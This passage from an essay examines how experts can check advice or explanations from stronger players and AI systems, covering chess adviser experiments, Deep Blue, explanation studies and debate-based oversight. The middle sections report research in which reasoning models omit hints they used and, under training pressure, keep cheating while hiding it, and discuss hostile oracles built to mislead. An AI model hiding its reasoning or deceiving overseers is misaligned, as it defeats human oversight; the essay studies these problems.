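The other 48 players knew only that each adviser was equally likely. To benefit from the advice, they had to judge it on its merits, and there is no sign that they could. After adjusting for the player's rating and the size of the original error, they kept their original answers 1.9 percentage points less often when the advice came from the master, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The true difference could be zero or as much as about 9 points, so the players may have had a weak ability to tell good advice from bad.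 Telling players who the adviser was widened the difference by about 17 points.

The uninformed players also overlooked a useful clue, which was how often an adviser agreed with them. Among the informed players in the stronger half, first answers matched the master's 42% of the time and the casual player's 27% of the time. If an unknown adviser agreed with five of a similar player's ten answers, the player could have put the odds that the adviser was the master at roughly three to one, treating the ten positions as independent. He would then have had good reason to follow that adviser on the other five. This method relies on the player's own answers being better than chance, and it does not show which of the adviser's answers are wrong.

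Players were more likely to change an answer the further it was from the truth, by about 4 percentage points for each pawn of error. This pattern could arise without any player recognising a mistake, because a good adviser is more likely to disagree with a bad first answer, and players rarely changed an answer when the adviser agreed with it.

The conditions of the experiment made it difficult for players to tell good advice from bad. They had an average of 24 seconds to reconsider each position, and the advisers gave only a number, with no moves or reasons. Players had also answered first, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers. They would probably have been more willing to do so with engine advice. Bouacida and colleagues used human advisers because chess players already treat engine analysis as the gold standard. Greater trust would have brought the players' scores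 closer to the advisers' scores, but it would not have helped players find the advisers' mistakes.

### Advisers who argue and lie

In 2023, a group of volunteers tried a game called deception chess. A weak player faces a computer opponent while three stronger players recommend moves and argue for them in a text chat. One adviser wants him to win and the other two want him to lose, and he doesn't know which is which. Unlike the judge in a formal debate, he has to choose a move every turn and has more dishonest advisers than honest ones.

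In the first game, the player's strength was equivalent to a US rating of 800 to 900, by the organiser's rough estimate. The computer's was 1200 to 1300 and the advisers' were 1500 to 1600. The player won, although on his own he would have been expected to score about 0.09 against an opponent 400 points stronger.

The details are less encouraging. On move 17, one of the dishonest advisers suggested advancing a pawn to d6, which was White's first serious mistake. The honest adviser had missed Black's best reply and didn't object. Four moves later, the honest adviser recommended an active queen move. A dishonest adviser warned that the queen might get trapped and said the suggestion was probably a plot, so the player chose a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the quieter move was best.

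On move 30, the honest adviser proposed pushing a pawn to f7, a sacrifice that would have led to a simple winning endgame. The move looked suspicious to everybody, and the player turned it down. This did no harm, because he had another way to win. At the end of the game, he gave one of the dishonest advisers a 70% probability of being the honest one.

So knowing whom to trust contributed little to his win. The dishonest advisers had suggested mostly good moves in the first half of the game to earn his confidence. At the end, one of them was only 90% sure which of the other two advisers was honest. The computer also gave away a pawn and weakened its own king. The honest adviser wondered afterwards whether he should have recommended less startling moves than the ones he believed in. If advisers do this, the player never hears about the moves he most needs help to find.

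In the second game, the gap in strength was wider. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on the website where they played. The computer had an official rating of 1400, which was probably too high. The player misread the notation at least once and moved the wrong pawn. The advisers couldn't discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they had to argue from general principles. The honest adviser struggled to show why his suggestions were better than the others.

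The player made the decisive mistake on move 22. A dishonest adviser encouraged him to take a rook with his knight, while the honest adviser insisted that this would be a terrible blunder. With time running out, he took the rook when he could have taken White's queen. White's queen then captured his queen, he got nothing in return, and he was checkmated twelve moves later.

The refutation was a single capture, easy to verify even for a player who wasn't strong. This player was also better at spotting liars than the first had been. He was sure that one of the dishonest advisers was lying, and when he learned that there were two, he correctly picked out the other with 90% confidence. Yet he lost, while the first player won despite misjudging his advisers. Two games between volunteers can't establish how often either outcome would occur, but they show why a game's result is a poor measure of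 the player's judgement.

### Friendly and hostile oracles

Two years before these games, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar test in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, with machines far stronger than the player as advisers. They call these advisers oracles, meaning AI systems that can only send and receive messages. At the start of a game, the player would get either a friendly oracle that aimed to help him win or a hostile one that aimed to make him lose. He would know the probability of each but not which one he had. Hostile oracles would be common enough that a player who always followed the advice would do worse than one who never listened.

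An ordinary engine told to play badly would make a poor hostile oracle, because the player would soon notice that its moves were terrible. An effective hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good to a human and only later turn out to be bad, so it needs a model of how people judge positions. Some of the strongest moves look absurd to a human, and a hostile oracle could make any argument that a friendly one makes for them. A friendly oracle may therefore do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can understand.

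Miller and colleagues suggest training the oracles against a simulated player before introducing humans. Their main measure would be how likely it must be that an oracle is friendly before the player should listen to it. They say that a threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. If good advice helps as much as bad advice hurts, a player who couldn't tell them apart should ignore an oracle with less than a 50% chance of being friendly. A threshold of 40% would mean he follows good advice one and a half times as often as bad advice, and a threshold of 20% would mean he follows it four times as often.

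They also saw that a player might follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. A player in a hopeless position has little to lose, so he may obey an oracle he distrusts. They would therefore track the player's estimate of his own chances. To see whether the advice had any effect, they would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then let him only keep that move or switch to one the oracle had suggested.

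### A better experiment

Researchers could combine parts of these designs to test whether experts can catch the mistakes of a superhuman player. They could show the expert one move at a time, as somebody suggested after the first deception chess game, instead of having the expert play a whole game. This would take less time, and a later blunder couldn't obscure an earlier good decision.

The hardest part is finding mistakes that a superhuman player actually makes and that researchers can prove are mistakes. Researchers could use the new eight-piece tablebases to do this. They would run a strong engine without access to these tables and look for positions in which its move turns a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss. They would then pair each with a similar position in which the engine's move was sound. Middlegame positions would be closer to ordinary chess, but researchers could check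 those moves only against another engine's longer search, which might repeat the first engine's errors.

The expert would choose a move before seeing the engine's, as Miller and colleagues proposed. If the moves matched, the researchers would exclude the position, since it couldn't show whether the expert can judge a move she would not have found. In the remaining positions, the engine's move would be wrong about half the time, and the expert would know this rate. She would decide whether to accept each move and say how confident she was. Some experts would see only the move, some would also see the engine's predicted continuation, and others would get a written reason as well. The reasons for bad moves would have to be as well written as those for good ones.

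The same players could help settle what Schut's grandmasters learned. Half would study examples of one concept, and the other half would study equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to it. If both groups then improved equally on new puzzles for the concept, the examples had probably just encouraged players to look for surprising moves. Half of each group would take the first and last sets of puzzles in reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning.

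Such an experiment would need more than four players. Suppose an expert judges 20 sound moves and 20 unsound ones, and accepts 14 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 15, so it could easily be luck. With ten experts who judged equally well, the standard error would fall to about 5. World champions have little time for this, which is why Schut and colleagues used only four puzzles per concept in each phase. But there are thousands of International Masters, and engines play far better than they do too.

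## Tests of explanations given after the answer

Near the end of the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov was winning. He had pawns side by side on f6 and g6, each two squares from promotion. Deep Blue could have prolonged the game by giving check with a rook on f5. Instead it moved the rook to d1, which lost at once. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7 and the Deep Blue team resigned.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made the machine play a random move. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt first dismissed this as nonsense in an online discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* He changed his mind when another participant quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by Campbell's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu. Hsu wrote that the machine had selected a check, and that a member of the team fixed the bug that night. The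 same bug had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training match.

Kasparov's side reportedly found a better reason for the move. Kasparov studied it that evening with a chess computer and concluded that Deep Blue had been calculating extraordinarily deeply, according to a story that the statistician Nate Silver told in 2012 and Boyd retells in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*. Chess analysis gives this explanation some support. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, published a 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn in which the check on f5 also loses. One line runs to move 58, by which time White has a queen and a rook against a single rook. A machine that had calculated all this might have had no reason to prefer the check.

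Any post-hoc explanation raises three separate questions: whether it is true of the move, whether it accurately describes what the machine did, and whether someone could have found an equally good explanation for a bad move. "The check would have lost as well" appears to be true of the position, but it doesn't describe what the machine did. It would also have fit almost any other move, because in a lost position the alternatives lose too.

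### What the bug explains

Two of the designers say the bug occurred, but its effect on Kasparov is conjecture. Campbell suspects that Kasparov lost the second game because the rook move made him overestimate the machine, though he admits that he doesn't know. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov calls the idea ridiculous and says the move had no effect on him. The match report by Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, gives Campbell's theory little support, since it doesn't mention the rook move and describes Deep Blue's play in the first game as exactly what Kasparov expected.

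The move that shocked Kasparov in the second game, a bishop to e4, came from an ordinary search. Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt reproduces, shows that the program rated a queen move highest until it searched one level deeper. The queen move's score then fell from 55 to 32, below the bishop move's 37. Journalists later confused the bishop move with the random move that the bug had produced in another game, which Kasparov's side had reportedly taken for deep calculation. TIME suggests that a glitch produced the bishop move, and Finley, writing for Wired, also conflates the two moves.

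The second game also contained a real error that Kasparov missed. He resigned in a position where, as analysts soon found, he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Wei's *Chasm of comprehension* quotes him as saying afterwards that the machine had played so brilliantly that he assumed it would have prevented the draw. Trust in the machine may not have been the only reason he missed it. He was also close to defeat after a miserable game, and Schaeffer and Plaat say the drawing line lay slightly beyond Deep Blue's own search.

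### More acceptance, less information

An explanation can make experts accept more of a machine's moves while making their acceptance worth less. Suppose that experts look at 100 good moves and 100 bad ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

| What the experts see | Good moves accepted | Bad moves accepted | Share of accepted moves that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 60 | 30 | 67% |
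| The move and an explanation | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| The move and a more useful explanation | 90 | 30 | 75% |

A move has a 50% chance of being good before the experts judge it. If they see only the move, their approval raises that chance to 60/90, or 67%. If they also see the explanation, their approval raises it to only 90/160, or 56%. In Goldman's terms, the strength of an endorsement falls from 60/30 = 2 to 90/70 = 1.3. A researcher who measured only how often the experts approved good moves would see a rise from 60 to 90 and conclude that the explanations had helped a great deal.

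The experts' rejections are more reliable when they see explanations. Without explanations, 40 of the 110 moves they reject are good (36%), compared with 10 of 40 (25%) with explanations. But their overall accuracy drops from 65% without explanations to 60% with them.

The explanations may have made the experts more lenient without making them worse at telling good moves from bad. Psychologists often model such decisions by assuming that each item leaves an impression of quality, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that a person accepts any item whose impression exceeds some threshold. On this model, accepting 60% of good moves and 30% of bad ones without explanations means that good moves look better by 0.78 standard deviations on average. With explanations, the rates of 90% and 70% give a difference of 0.76, so the experts can tell the moves apart about as well as before but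 have lowered their threshold. In that case, telling them to be stricter could undo most of the harm. A warning would not help if their impressions had become less accurate. Researchers can distinguish these two possibilities by asking people how confident they are in each verdict.

Explanations can lead experts to accept more bad moves, but this is hard to see in their overall score when the engine is strong. Perhaps 10 of every 1,000 moves by such an engine are bad. With explanations, the experts would accept seven of those 10 instead of three, but they would wrongly reject only 99 good moves instead of 396. They would judge 894 of the 1,000 moves correctly, up from 601.

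### Reasons people give for their own choices

The number of bad moves the experts accept depends largely on how easy it is to write a convincing reason for one. Experiments on how people explain their own choices suggest that this is often very easy.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them often resembled the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation. They concluded that people often explain themselves as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause.

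Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues came closer to testing whether a wrong answer gets an equally good explanation. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they justified a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. The researchers compared these reasons with the reasons for real choices and found hardly any difference in how specific, emotional or certain they were. They called the effect choice blindness.

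Explanations of chess moves can be checked against play, so a grandmaster who defends a blunder may find that it loses a rook. Explanations of why one face is more attractive than another can't be checked this way, because there is no fact about which is more attractive. The comparison therefore applies best to quiet moves. For example, no single line of play is likely to disprove the claim that a bishop retreats because it will be safer.

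The listener's sense of understanding is unreliable too. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. A chess player who thinks she understands a commentator could check in the same way, by writing down what the move prevents and then trying to use it at the board.

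People readily confabulate, yet others still rely on their reasons. In an essay for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers explain that people question one another's reasons instead of taking them at face value. They propose treating AI systems similarly. A user can change an assumption and ask what follows, compare answers to related questions, or confront the system with something it said the day before. They warn that a capable system might pass all these checks and still be unreliable. A chess engine that misjudges a fortress illustrates this, since it may give the same wrong evaluation however often someone asks.

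### Explanations of wrong answers

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people reject an AI system's mistakes. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. They saw answers recommended by an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The recommendations improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

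The systems in that study are now old, and its explanations of the reviews were mostly highlighted words. Language models write far more fluent explanations, but a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. In the experiment, 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers included explanations, people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

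Also in 2025, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had a language model argue for false verdicts on news headlines. A wrong verdict misled people more when it came with an explanation than when the system only labelled the headline true or false. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, which reduced the effect. Both experiments suggest that readers notice when an explanation is badly made, but find it much harder to reject a wrong answer when its explanation is consistent.

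Explanations work better when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the way out of mazes with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people followed the wrong advice less often if the system also highlighted its proposed route. They could trace the route and see whether it ran into a wall, which took much less effort than solving the maze.

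The highlighted route is a certificate, like the list of White's moves in a forced mate, because it supports an exit only if it leads there. A sentence saying that the left-hand exit "looks more promising" would have given readers no way to check the answer. Whether an explanation lets readers check the answer probably accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. The review explanations pointed to words that supported the answer, but a mixed review contains words that support either answer.

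None of these studies involved experts judging a machine far above their level. In most, the participants could have worked out the answer themselves. A grandmaster with an engine has more knowledge to test an explanation against than these participants had, but also much better reason to assume the engine is right, as Kasparov did.

### Whether the explanation describes the machine

Many recent AI systems write out long reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning were a faithful record of how the system reached its answer, a reader could search it for the step that went wrong.

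In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

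Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint, so the models had not left it out to save space. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it instead gave an elaborate argument for the wrong answer that looked as good as an argument for the right one.

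These results concern easy hints, which a model can use without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found later in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to solve without written reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence on hard tasks, but training can make it unreliable. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it stopped mentioning the intention but in many cases kept cheating. All of these models are now old, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

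An explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its answer and still justify that answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. The model had not used that method, but anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95.

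There is a good case for accepting a sound justification even if it doesn't describe the process that produced the answer. Its soundness depends on the subject matter, not on the history of the person or machine that offers it. The theorem about knots, for instance, is no less certain because an opaque network suggested it. If justifications had to be faithful, people would also have to reject many of their own best arguments, given what Nisbett and Wilson found.

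The defence works when the justification is complete enough to check without trusting its source. An explanation of a quiet bishop retreat is rarely that complete. Even if the bishop is safer on its new square, the reader cannot tell whether that outweighs the time the move takes, and has to trust the engine for this judgement. If the bishop's safety played no part in the engine's choice, the explanation gives the reader no reason to think the engine weighed safety against time correctly. Faithfulness also matters for predicting when the machine will fail. Someone who believed the model's account of how it adds would expect mistakes in carrying, and might look for errors in the wrong sums.

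### Human concepts inside a chess network

To explain a chess program faithfully, researchers can look at the numbers inside it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that chooses moves without searching and plays at about grandmaster strength. They collected positions that experts had labelled with one of six concepts, such as a knight outpost, an advanced square where enemy pawns cannot easily drive the knight away. They then tried to tell from the network's internal numbers whether a position contained a given concept. Guessing would be right about half the time.

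They repeated the test with 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The rules of movement and the value of an outpost stay the same, but memorised openings are useless, and the network plays much worse. With the most accurate of three methods, detection fell from 83.6% in standard chess to 72.4% in Chess960 for knight outposts, from 85.7% to 74.6% for pawn play in the centre, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

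Lomasov and colleagues give the loss as 10–20% and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. Their results show a smaller loss, between about 1 and 12 percentage points depending on the concept and method. The inference is also weaker than it sounds, because they fitted their detectors to standard positions and a detector may have learned peculiarities of that collection. Part of the loss could then come from the detector, while the network represents outposts just as well as before. Detectors trained only on Chess960 positions often did no better, but they had just 40 positions per concept to learn from.

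Concepts were also easier to detect in the network's early layers than in its late ones. In the fifteenth of 18 layers, accuracy was typically 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues take this to mean that the network's thinking becomes alien as it approaches a decision. Another explanation is possible, because the early layers hold something close to a description of the board. A knight outpost is a fact about the board, so a detector might find it there whether or not the network uses it. The late layers may have dropped information no longer needed to choose a move.

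To test the explanation that a network chose a move to gain an outpost, researchers could change the numbers that represent the outpost and see whether the network then chooses a different move. This would be a better test than a successful detector, which is not enough on its own to support the explanation.

### Dividing an evaluation among the pieces

Other tools leave the inside of the engine alone and change the board. Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides an engine's evaluation among the pieces. He first converts the evaluation into White's chance of winning,

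*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*s*)),

where *s* is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +0.4 pawns becomes about 54%. He then removes pieces in different combinations, asks the engine about each altered board, and works out how much each piece contributes on average.

One of his positions has only three pieces besides the kings. White has rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a queen, and the engine gives White a 50% chance. To find what the rook on e4 contributes, imagine putting the three pieces on the board one at a time. There are six possible orders, and the rook's effect depends on what is already there:

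| Already on the board | White's chance before the rook | White's chance after | Gain in points | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 98.3% | 48.3 | 2 |
| The other rook | 98.0% | 99.7% | 1.7 | 1 |
| The queen | 1.7% | 27.7% | 26.0 | 1 |
| The other rook and the queen | 28.3% | 50.0% | 21.7 | 2 |

The average over the six orders is 28 points. The other rook also gets 28 points and the queen gets −56, so the contributions cancel and White's chance stays at 50%. Economists use this average, called a Shapley value, to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

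Spinnato points out that a piece's value is different from the effect of removing it from the actual board. The rook on e4 has a value of 28 points, but removing it lowers White's chance by 21.7. The other 6.3 points come from the altered boards. In another of his examples, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because White could give checkmate without it on several of the altered boards. A reader who took this as a fact about the real position might look for a checkmate that isn't there.

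The method has practical limits too. The engine cannot evaluate a board without a king, so the kings get no value, even in a position where the best move is a quiet king move. The number of boards to evaluate also doubles with each additional piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings produce 16,384 boards, which is about the practical maximum, while the 30 at the start of a game produce over a billion.

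A more basic problem is that the contributions always add up to the engine's evaluation. If the engine misjudged a fortress, the method would still divide the wrong number among the pieces. The result is faithful in the narrow sense that it comes from the engine's own outputs, but nothing about its form would alert a reader to the mistake.

Comparing two engines may be more useful. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Spinnato found that Stockfish gave White a 91% chance of winning and Leela gave 67%. The engines differed most over a white rook and the black queen. A grandmaster could therefore examine those two pieces instead of the whole board, though the comparison doesn't show which engine is right. Spinnato has not yet tested whether his explanations help anyone learn.

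### Tests that an explanation can fail

A fluent explanation can accompany a good move or a bad one, so readers need tests that don't rely on fluency. One test is to use the explanation to predict the engine's moves in new positions. Suppose a player reads that an engine gives more weight to a safe bishop than to a lead in development, then guesses which of two moves it will choose in each of 20 new positions. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The player should also take the same test before reading the explanation, because strong players can already predict many engine moves.

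Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a test of this type on language models in 2023. The models' explanations often led people to wrongly predict the models' answers to closely related questions, and more convincing explanations were little better at helping people predict those answers.

However, people who can predict a machine's output may still miss its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how a simple version of the model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing when it had made a large error. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted these participants from the apartment's unusual features.

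A reader can also test an explanation by making a small change to the position. A move should fail once the supposed reason for it is gone, as Unzicker's queen move does with the knight back on e6. If the explanation never mentions a pawn on the far side of the board, removing that pawn should normally make no difference. It is best to say in advance which change should make the move fail. If someone explains a sacrifice by "activity" but cannot name any change that would make it unsound, no position could contradict the explanation.

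The same change to a position can test whether an explanation is true of the move and whether it is true of the machine. For the first test, the reader has to establish whether the move is still good in the altered position, using a tablebase or a long search. The second only requires seeing whether the machine still plays it. Kasparov's team could have settled the question of the rook move with the second test if they had had access to Deep Blue. The theory of deep foresight implied that the machine would avoid the check on f5 whenever it had time to see that the check lost. But with the bug gone, it would presumably have given the check. Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's calculations during the match, but IBM resisted.

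The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it improves a weaker player. An experiment could have three groups of players study the same moves, one with matching explanations, one with explanations of other moves, and one with none. If the first two groups improved equally, the players had learned from the moves or the practice.

Even a real improvement would not prove that the explanation was true, because a false rule can produce good moves. For example, a beginner might keep the queen at home because "the queen is weak in the opening", when the real reason to do so is that an early queen is easy to attack. The new positions should include some in which the explained idea leads to a mistake, because players who have only learned to copy the engine's habits will follow the idea there too.

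## Experiments that give the checker help

Someone who reads a machine's explanation of its own answer hears only one side. Researchers have tried giving the judge help, such as a second system that argues for a different answer or points out flaws. They call this scalable oversight, a term for methods that let people keep supervising AI systems that become more capable than they are. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers and judges only moderately weaker than the system they judge, so the results may not hold when the gap is larger.

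### Two models and a story the judge has not read

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and tried it on images, with two debaters revealing small parts of a picture to a judge who could not see the rest. Later researchers used reading comprehension because they could make anyone an expert by giving them the text. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates between people did not help judges. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

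In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got the method to work with language models as debaters. They chose hard questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges never saw the story, but a tool marked every quotation that matched it word for word, and the researchers told the judges to trust only marked quotations.

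For comparison, they tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% | 92.5% |

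(The 89% comes from an earlier study and is probably too low for these questions.) Debate made the human judges nearly as accurate as people who had read the story. The judges could also tell when they were likely to be right. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

The experiment also tested the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations.

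These judges could have understood the story, but they had no access to it. A marked quotation gave them some of the missing information, which they could use at once. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information. They add that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

Hiding a text from the judge is a useful test of whether debate can bring out evidence, but we learn little from it about a judge who has all the evidence and can't see what follows from it. A grandmaster puzzled by an engine's move is in this situation. She can see the whole position but lacks the engine's search, which quotations can't supply. The closest chess equivalent of this experiment would be a strong player who can't see the board and has to listen to two others describe it.

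### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations using nine sets of questions, three with a text hidden from the judge and six without. The subjects included mathematics, logic and science, and all the judges were language models. On the questions with a hidden text, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving judges the text helped more.

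On the text-only questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. Debate can apparently fail to help because the judge is too weak to follow it or is strong enough not to need it.

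Kenton and colleagues also tested a model that argued for the answer it thought was right, as an honest but fallible assistant would. It chose correctly on 84% of the same text-only questions. In consultancy, where only this model argued, judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong answers. When a second model argued against the choice, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Because most answers were right, the best judge's overall accuracy stayed about the same and weaker judges' accuracy fell. Whether adding the second model is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

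Newer studies use human judges again and no longer hide a text from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy in judging factual claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while language models playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

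The largest recent experiment is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

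In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects human judgement, but the debate figures are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards. Every other group in the study began at 50–52%, so part of the gain may be a return to normal after an unlucky start, and 92 people guessing at random could easily give 53 correct answers.

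A second group of 127 people read debates and then discussed them with each other. Their accuracy had already risen from 52% to 63% before the discussion began. In the two groups together, 104 of 219 people were right before the debate and 133 (61%) were right afterwards, an increase that is very unlikely to be luck. The 61% is 12 percentage points better than consultancy, with a standard error of about 6.5. Discussion did not raise accuracy further, but a vote weighted by confidence did better, raising the accuracy of small groups from 45.8% to 65.3%.

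Debate probably helps people when there is no hidden text, but much less than it helped Khan's judges. Carro's judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in Khan's study. Khan's judges had weeks of practice, whereas Carro's each judged a single debate. Carro's questions were about facts the participants didn't know rather than long chains of reasoning, and no outside specialist had checked the answers.

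*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations with a language model that had no opponent. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the correct answer. This is discouraging for experts facing a stronger machine, because they most need help with results on which they have no firm view.

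### A critic instead of an opponent

A critic has to say what is wrong with an answer, or that nothing is, but doesn't have to defend a rival answer. William Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that criticisms written by language models helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. Nat McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that model-written criticisms also helped people find bugs in computer code, though the critics sometimes described problems that did not exist.

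False alarms matter most when the system under review is usually right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine plays 990 sound moves and 10 unsound ones, and a critic objects to 8 of the unsound moves and 5% of the sound ones, or about 50. Only 8 of its roughly 58 objections are correct. A grandmaster who accepted them all would discard about six sound moves for each mistake she avoided, so she has to be able to tell good objections from bad ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of oversight methods, found it hard to give meaningful help to people who could see the output of a system they knew was usually right.

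In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write a program or solve a visual puzzle, and had another copy of it say whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers tried this with five pairs of models and compared it with letting the first model argue for its answer unopposed. They measured both the judge's acceptance of wrong answers and its rejection of correct ones.

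In three of the pairs, adding a critic cut the judge's rate of endorsing wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the rate of rejecting right ones. The critics' errors were mostly failures to object to a wrong answer, especially on the puzzles, rather than invented flaws. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit.

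The critic did not help in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also did less checking themselves when they had a critic. One checked the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This judge summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

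Even in the successful pairs, the judges ended up only about as accurate as the critic. A critic can therefore raise a judge's accuracy only to about its own level. If a copy of an engine criticises the engine's moves, it will probably miss the same fortress. A different program might catch it, but someone still has to decide which program is right.

These critics were only following instructions, and a critic trained to win may behave differently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played two roles, called Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a smaller, fixed model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice received a higher reward when the judge called her answer correct, and Bob received a higher reward when it didn't.

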